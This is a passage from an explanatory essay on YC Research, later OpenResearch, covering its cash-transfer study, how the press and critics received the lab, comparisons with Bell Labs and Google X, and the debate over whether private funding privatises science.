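That experiment became the lab's main work. It paid 1,000 people with low incomes in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The payments totaled almost $40 million, of which OpenAI supplied $24 million through the lab. The lab reported only $17.9 million in total spending from 2020 to 2023, so at least some of the money must have reached participants without being recorded as the lab's spending. The experiment took patience and a lot of money, as Altman had expected of YCR's work, but he and his colleagues had to find most of that money outside the original $10 million.

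According to Impala's *Open Research Lab*, the lab changed its name in early 2020, a few months before YC announced the separation. The filings support YC's statement that the lab had already been running independently. In 2017 a related organisation paid Clark $187,500 on top of his lab salary, but in 2019 the lab reported no related organisations.

OpenResearch's *About us* describes a lab that runs its own projects and works with university researchers. Its recent work includes research on the economic effects of AI. The lab spent $3.8 million in 2024. Altman is still on the board, along with Clark and Elizabeth Rhodes, the research director who led the cash study.

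## How the press, researchers and critics received it

The press welcomed YC Research and asked few questions about it. Altman had not named the first group or its field, so reporters had little to work from beyond his post, and several mostly quoted it. Individual readers raised harder questions. One asked what would happen to researchers whose projects failed, and another feared that labs like this would make it easier for the government to stop paying for science.

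### What reporters added to the post

Jessica Lessin of The Information interviewed Altman at YC's San Francisco office. She listed examples of open-ended fields, including artificial intelligence and antivirals, in her own words, so Altman may not have supplied them. She also reported that he was preparing a venture fund to invest further in YC companies but would not yet discuss it. YC was therefore preparing to become a larger investor just as it started a nonprofit lab.

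The Verge added that the first group would have ten researchers, a number that is not in Altman's post but fits the seven to ten people he had proposed to Musk in June. In two places The Verge changed the meaning of the post. It reported that YCR would seek more funding "from investors", but Altman had written only that YC would raise more money, and a nonprofit cannot pay investors a share of its profits. It also reported that YC expected some research to take 25 years or more, whereas Altman had said he would not mind if it did.

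VentureBeat guessed that the lab might study self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "ways to benefit social causes", none of which came from Altman. Its reporter also thought that the lab's free results might lead to more startups, which YC would welcome. The same article quoted Altman's statement that YC was not starting the lab to add to its profits, but VentureBeat did not discuss whether YC might profit from those startups anyway. Anyone could build a company on free research, but YC would probably hear about the work early and could invest before others did.

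The remaining reports added very little. TNW summarised the post in a few sentences and called the lab's work "moonshot projects", a term Altman had not used. For Inverse, Ronson wrote that YC wanted to revolutionise science funding as it had startup funding, and noted that nobody yet knew what the lab would fund. The comparison is a little misleading, since Altman planned to employ researchers directly rather than back other people's labs. Crowdfund Insider mostly quoted the post.

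The Verge, VentureBeat, TNW and Ronson reported the $10 million and the free intellectual property without asking how long the money would last, who would sit on the board or who would own any patents. None mentioned Altman's process for dangerous technology.

VentureBeat's second article was more informative because Hacker News readers had asked the questions. Technochrone reposted it on 9 October as *Sam Altman talks YC Research, stock options, and coffee at Hacker News* (2015). Most of Altman's comments that week about money and running the groups come from this article. He also said the lab would operate only in the United States at first but might expand abroad.

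### Bell Labs and Google X

Reporters explained the new lab by comparing it to Bell Labs and Google X. The Verge called it "an homage of sorts to Bell Labs", the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, where researchers developed the transistor and the laser. Altman had encouraged that comparison by telling The Information that it would be "fun as an experiment" to try to recreate that environment. VentureBeat compared the lab to Google X, which The Verge also mentioned. Google X was Google's laboratory for projects such as self-driving cars and internet balloons.

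| | YC Research, as announced | Bell Labs | Google X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Altman's $10 million, then other donors | A regulated telephone monopoly | Google's advertising business |
| Results | Free to everyone | Patents belonging to the Bell companies | Kept by the parent company |
| Size | One group of about ten | Thousands of staff | Many ideas, few of which became staffed projects |
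| Time horizon | 25 years acceptable | Decades | Roughly 5 to 10 years |

YCR most resembled Bell Labs in its planned working conditions, which is what Altman was talking about. Bell's researchers had autonomy and plenty of time, and YCR's were to have both. Bell's telephone network also gave its scientists a constant supply of practical problems, and Altman hoped YC's startups would do much the same for YCR.

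Bell could afford those conditions because its customers had no alternative. *The economics of discovery, with Ben Reinhardt*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, begins the usual history of American research with companies like Bell's owner putting near-monopoly profits into their own laboratories. YCR had no such income and Altman had no way to create it, so he could copy Bell's patience only for as long as he and other donors chose to pay for it.

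Bell also did not plan to give its inventions away. The government had sued it for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and the 1956 settlement forced it to license all its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. It found that free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

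This is encouraging evidence for Altman's promise of free IP, but Bell still dominated telecommunications after 1956, so a newcomer with free use of its patents still had to compete with Bell itself. If YCR gave away an invention in a market that one company controlled, that might help newcomers just as little. The settlement also covered patents that Bell already held, on research already paid for, so it cannot show whether a lab that promises in advance to give everything away will find enough money to invent anything.

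Google X resembles YCR mainly in pursuing unlikely projects outside its parent's ordinary business. Its head, Astro Teller, told Popular Science in 2015 that for every idea on the scale of the self-driving car, the lab looked at about 1,000 ideas for a few hours each (Popular Science's *Google [X]’s Astro Teller Sees The Future*). The lab, now called X, aims at "significant growth for Alphabet", its parent company, according to X's *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*. Benton Institute's *The Secrets of Google’s Moonshot Factory* describes the lab's purpose as creating companies that could become the next Google and says its mission is not philanthropic.

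X is therefore much more like Y Combinator than like YC Research. Both X and YC consider many ideas, drop most of them and keep a stake in the few that succeed. Altman had founded YCR for work that did not suit this method. The phrase "Y Combinator's Google[x]" described YCR's ambition fairly well, but it gave readers a poor idea of who would own the results.

### Think Lab's proposal

Think Lab's post also compared YCR with Bell Labs. It credited Bell's success partly to encouraging people in different fields to talk to each other, even through the design of its hallways. That would be hard to copy in a lab with one group of ten. Think Lab proposed that YCR share unfinished work online to serve the same purpose.

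Think Lab's post argued that YC's advice to founders should also apply to scientists. YC tells founders to share ideas early, because feedback improves the good ones and saves time on the bad ones. The post blamed scientists' secrecy on a "17th century reward system" that leads them to hoard knowledge. Think Lab's own platform was meant to reward outsiders for useful comments as well.

Altman's plans for pay would have removed part of the obstacle to sharing unfinished work. Scientists who publish first get most of the credit, so showing such work to a rival is risky when a job depends on papers. YCR would not tie its researchers' pay to papers, so they could be more relaxed about sharing. But anyone who hoped to return to a university would still need publications, and Think Lab did not explain how universities would count its rewards.

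Early sharing would also have been hard to combine with Altman's process for dangerous technology. A researcher may not know that work is dangerous until it is nearly finished, and by then outsiders would have seen most of it. The proposal is much better suited to a mathematical problem than to a program for breaking into computers. Altman's terms allowed a group to work in Think Lab's way but did not require it.

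### Failure and academic careers

A Hacker News participant had also raised the difficulty of returning to a university, in the question about young researchers whose YCR projects failed. According to VentureBeat, the participant thought the head of such a project might need support. Altman replied that this difficulty was something "f*cked up about academia" and another reason to create alternatives.

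Altman's reply was a reasonable criticism of universities, but it did not answer the question of what YCR would do for the researcher. He might have offered a second project, a guaranteed period of salary or help with publishing negative results, but VentureBeat reported no such offer. If universities punish failure as severely as he believed, his researchers needed more protection from them, since a lab with one group could hardly employ everyone who left academia for good.

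The risk would also have been much lower for people with established reputations or skills that industry wanted. A programmer whose project failed could probably have found a well-paid job at a technology company, perhaps through YC's network, and a famous scientist might have suffered very little. A young biologist with three years of unpublished work would have had fewer places to go. The plan was therefore riskiest for the unknown outsiders whom Altman said he would especially welcome.

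Other readers were more enthusiastic. Rahnema, a former scientist, called the lab "a major step in the right direction" in *Y Combinator Research Lab*, a discussion on the product-listing site Product Hunt, and hoped that it would move science away from "churning out papers". Another reader, Hasnain, called it "an awesome move" on the day of the announcement and quoted part of Altman's footnote on pay. Both were personal reactions posted online and are weak evidence of what scientists in general thought.

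### The objection that private labs privatise science

The most serious criticism of the whole idea came in a few sentences from a blogger at Fulcra, who called the lab "noble but scary". The blogger thought that it might offer an alternative to for-profit research while public support declined, but that it was "privatizing in its own right" and could let that support decline further.

One worry is that rich people will decide what scientists study. A separate worry is that their generosity will give politicians an excuse to cut public research. Altman's promise of free IP does not remove either worry, because it concerned the results of research, not the choice of subject or the source of the money.

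A year and a half before YC Research was founded, The New York Times' *Billionaires With Big Ideas Are Privatizing American Science* (2014) described rapid growth in research paid for by wealthy donors. Steven Edwards, a policy analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told the newspaper that science was increasingly following "the particular preferences of individuals with huge amounts of money". Federal agencies ask panels of experts to judge proposals and try to spread grants across regions and social groups, but donors don't have to do either. Critics quoted in the article feared that donors would favour elite universities and fashionable subjects over basic research.

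The complaint about basic research applied less to YCR, which existed to do that kind of work. But its first subject was AI, on which Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, and Altman and Musk chose it without consulting any public body. Altman could fairly have answered that expert panels are bad at recognising heretical ideas. The New York Times itself reported that many scientists had turned to donors after federal agencies rejected them. Science may well benefit from several kinds of funder with different tastes, as long as private money adds to public funding rather than replacing it.

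There is some evidence that politicians were tempted to replace government funding of science with private money. In 2013 a U.S. House committee held a hearing on a privately funded space telescope to look for dangerous asteroids. The project's head testified that it would cost $450 million, about half of what the government would have spent. Committee members suggested that such projects could lower federal spending. Robert Conn, the president of the Kavli Foundation, a large private funder of science, had long worried about this reaction. "Philanthropy is no substitute for government funding," he told a newspaper.

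Some legislators at the hearing liked the idea, but that does not show that private giving caused any cuts. Federal research spending was already falling by then, and The New York Times traced the decline to the budget battles that followed the Republican victory in the 2010 House elections, not to philanthropy. It also reported a case where private money led to public money, when scientists from brain institutes funded by Fred Kavli and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, helped plan the $100 million federal brain research programme that President Obama announced in 2013.

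A decade later, President Trump's proposed budget for 2026 would have cut federal funding for basic and applied research by 37%, according to an estimate in Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). Despite the growth of private giving, Congress rejected the cuts and passed a nearly flat budget. Donors could not have made up the difference. Foundations and other nonprofits directly supplied roughly $17 billion in 2023, about 15% of the nearly $115 billion spent on basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutions, while the Stanford Social Innovation Review put the proposed cuts at $30.5 billion.

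Even the Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025), which represents private funders, stated that giving cannot replace sustained public investment. Mark Raizen, a physicist who relies mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that federal agencies renew grants for good work, while foundations tend to lose interest once an idea is proven and no longer risky. Altman's plan to employ researchers for as long as 25 years would have avoided this problem if the money had been available.

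In the statement that the Fulcra blogger was responding to, Altman argued that government, universities and companies were all failing fundamental research. If he was right about all three, there was good reason to try a fourth kind of institution.

This explains why Altman wanted a lab, but it does not answer the blogger, who agreed that public support was declining and feared that private labs would make the decline easier to accept. Altman could have called for more federal money alongside his own, as Conn did, but his post does not. He came somewhat closer to a reply on Hacker News, where he described the money of donors who had contacted him as "potential energy" that had "been looking for something to do". This suggests that YCR would attract new money to research rather than divert it from elsewhere. That may be true, but a legislator could still use private funding as an excuse to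 cut a budget, wherever the money came from.

YCR was unlikely to prompt cuts in government research funding, since no government could present $10 million as a substitute for its research budget. But the worry about control applied from the start, even to a lab this small, because Altman had promised the public free use of YCR's inventions without offering it a say in what the lab worked on.
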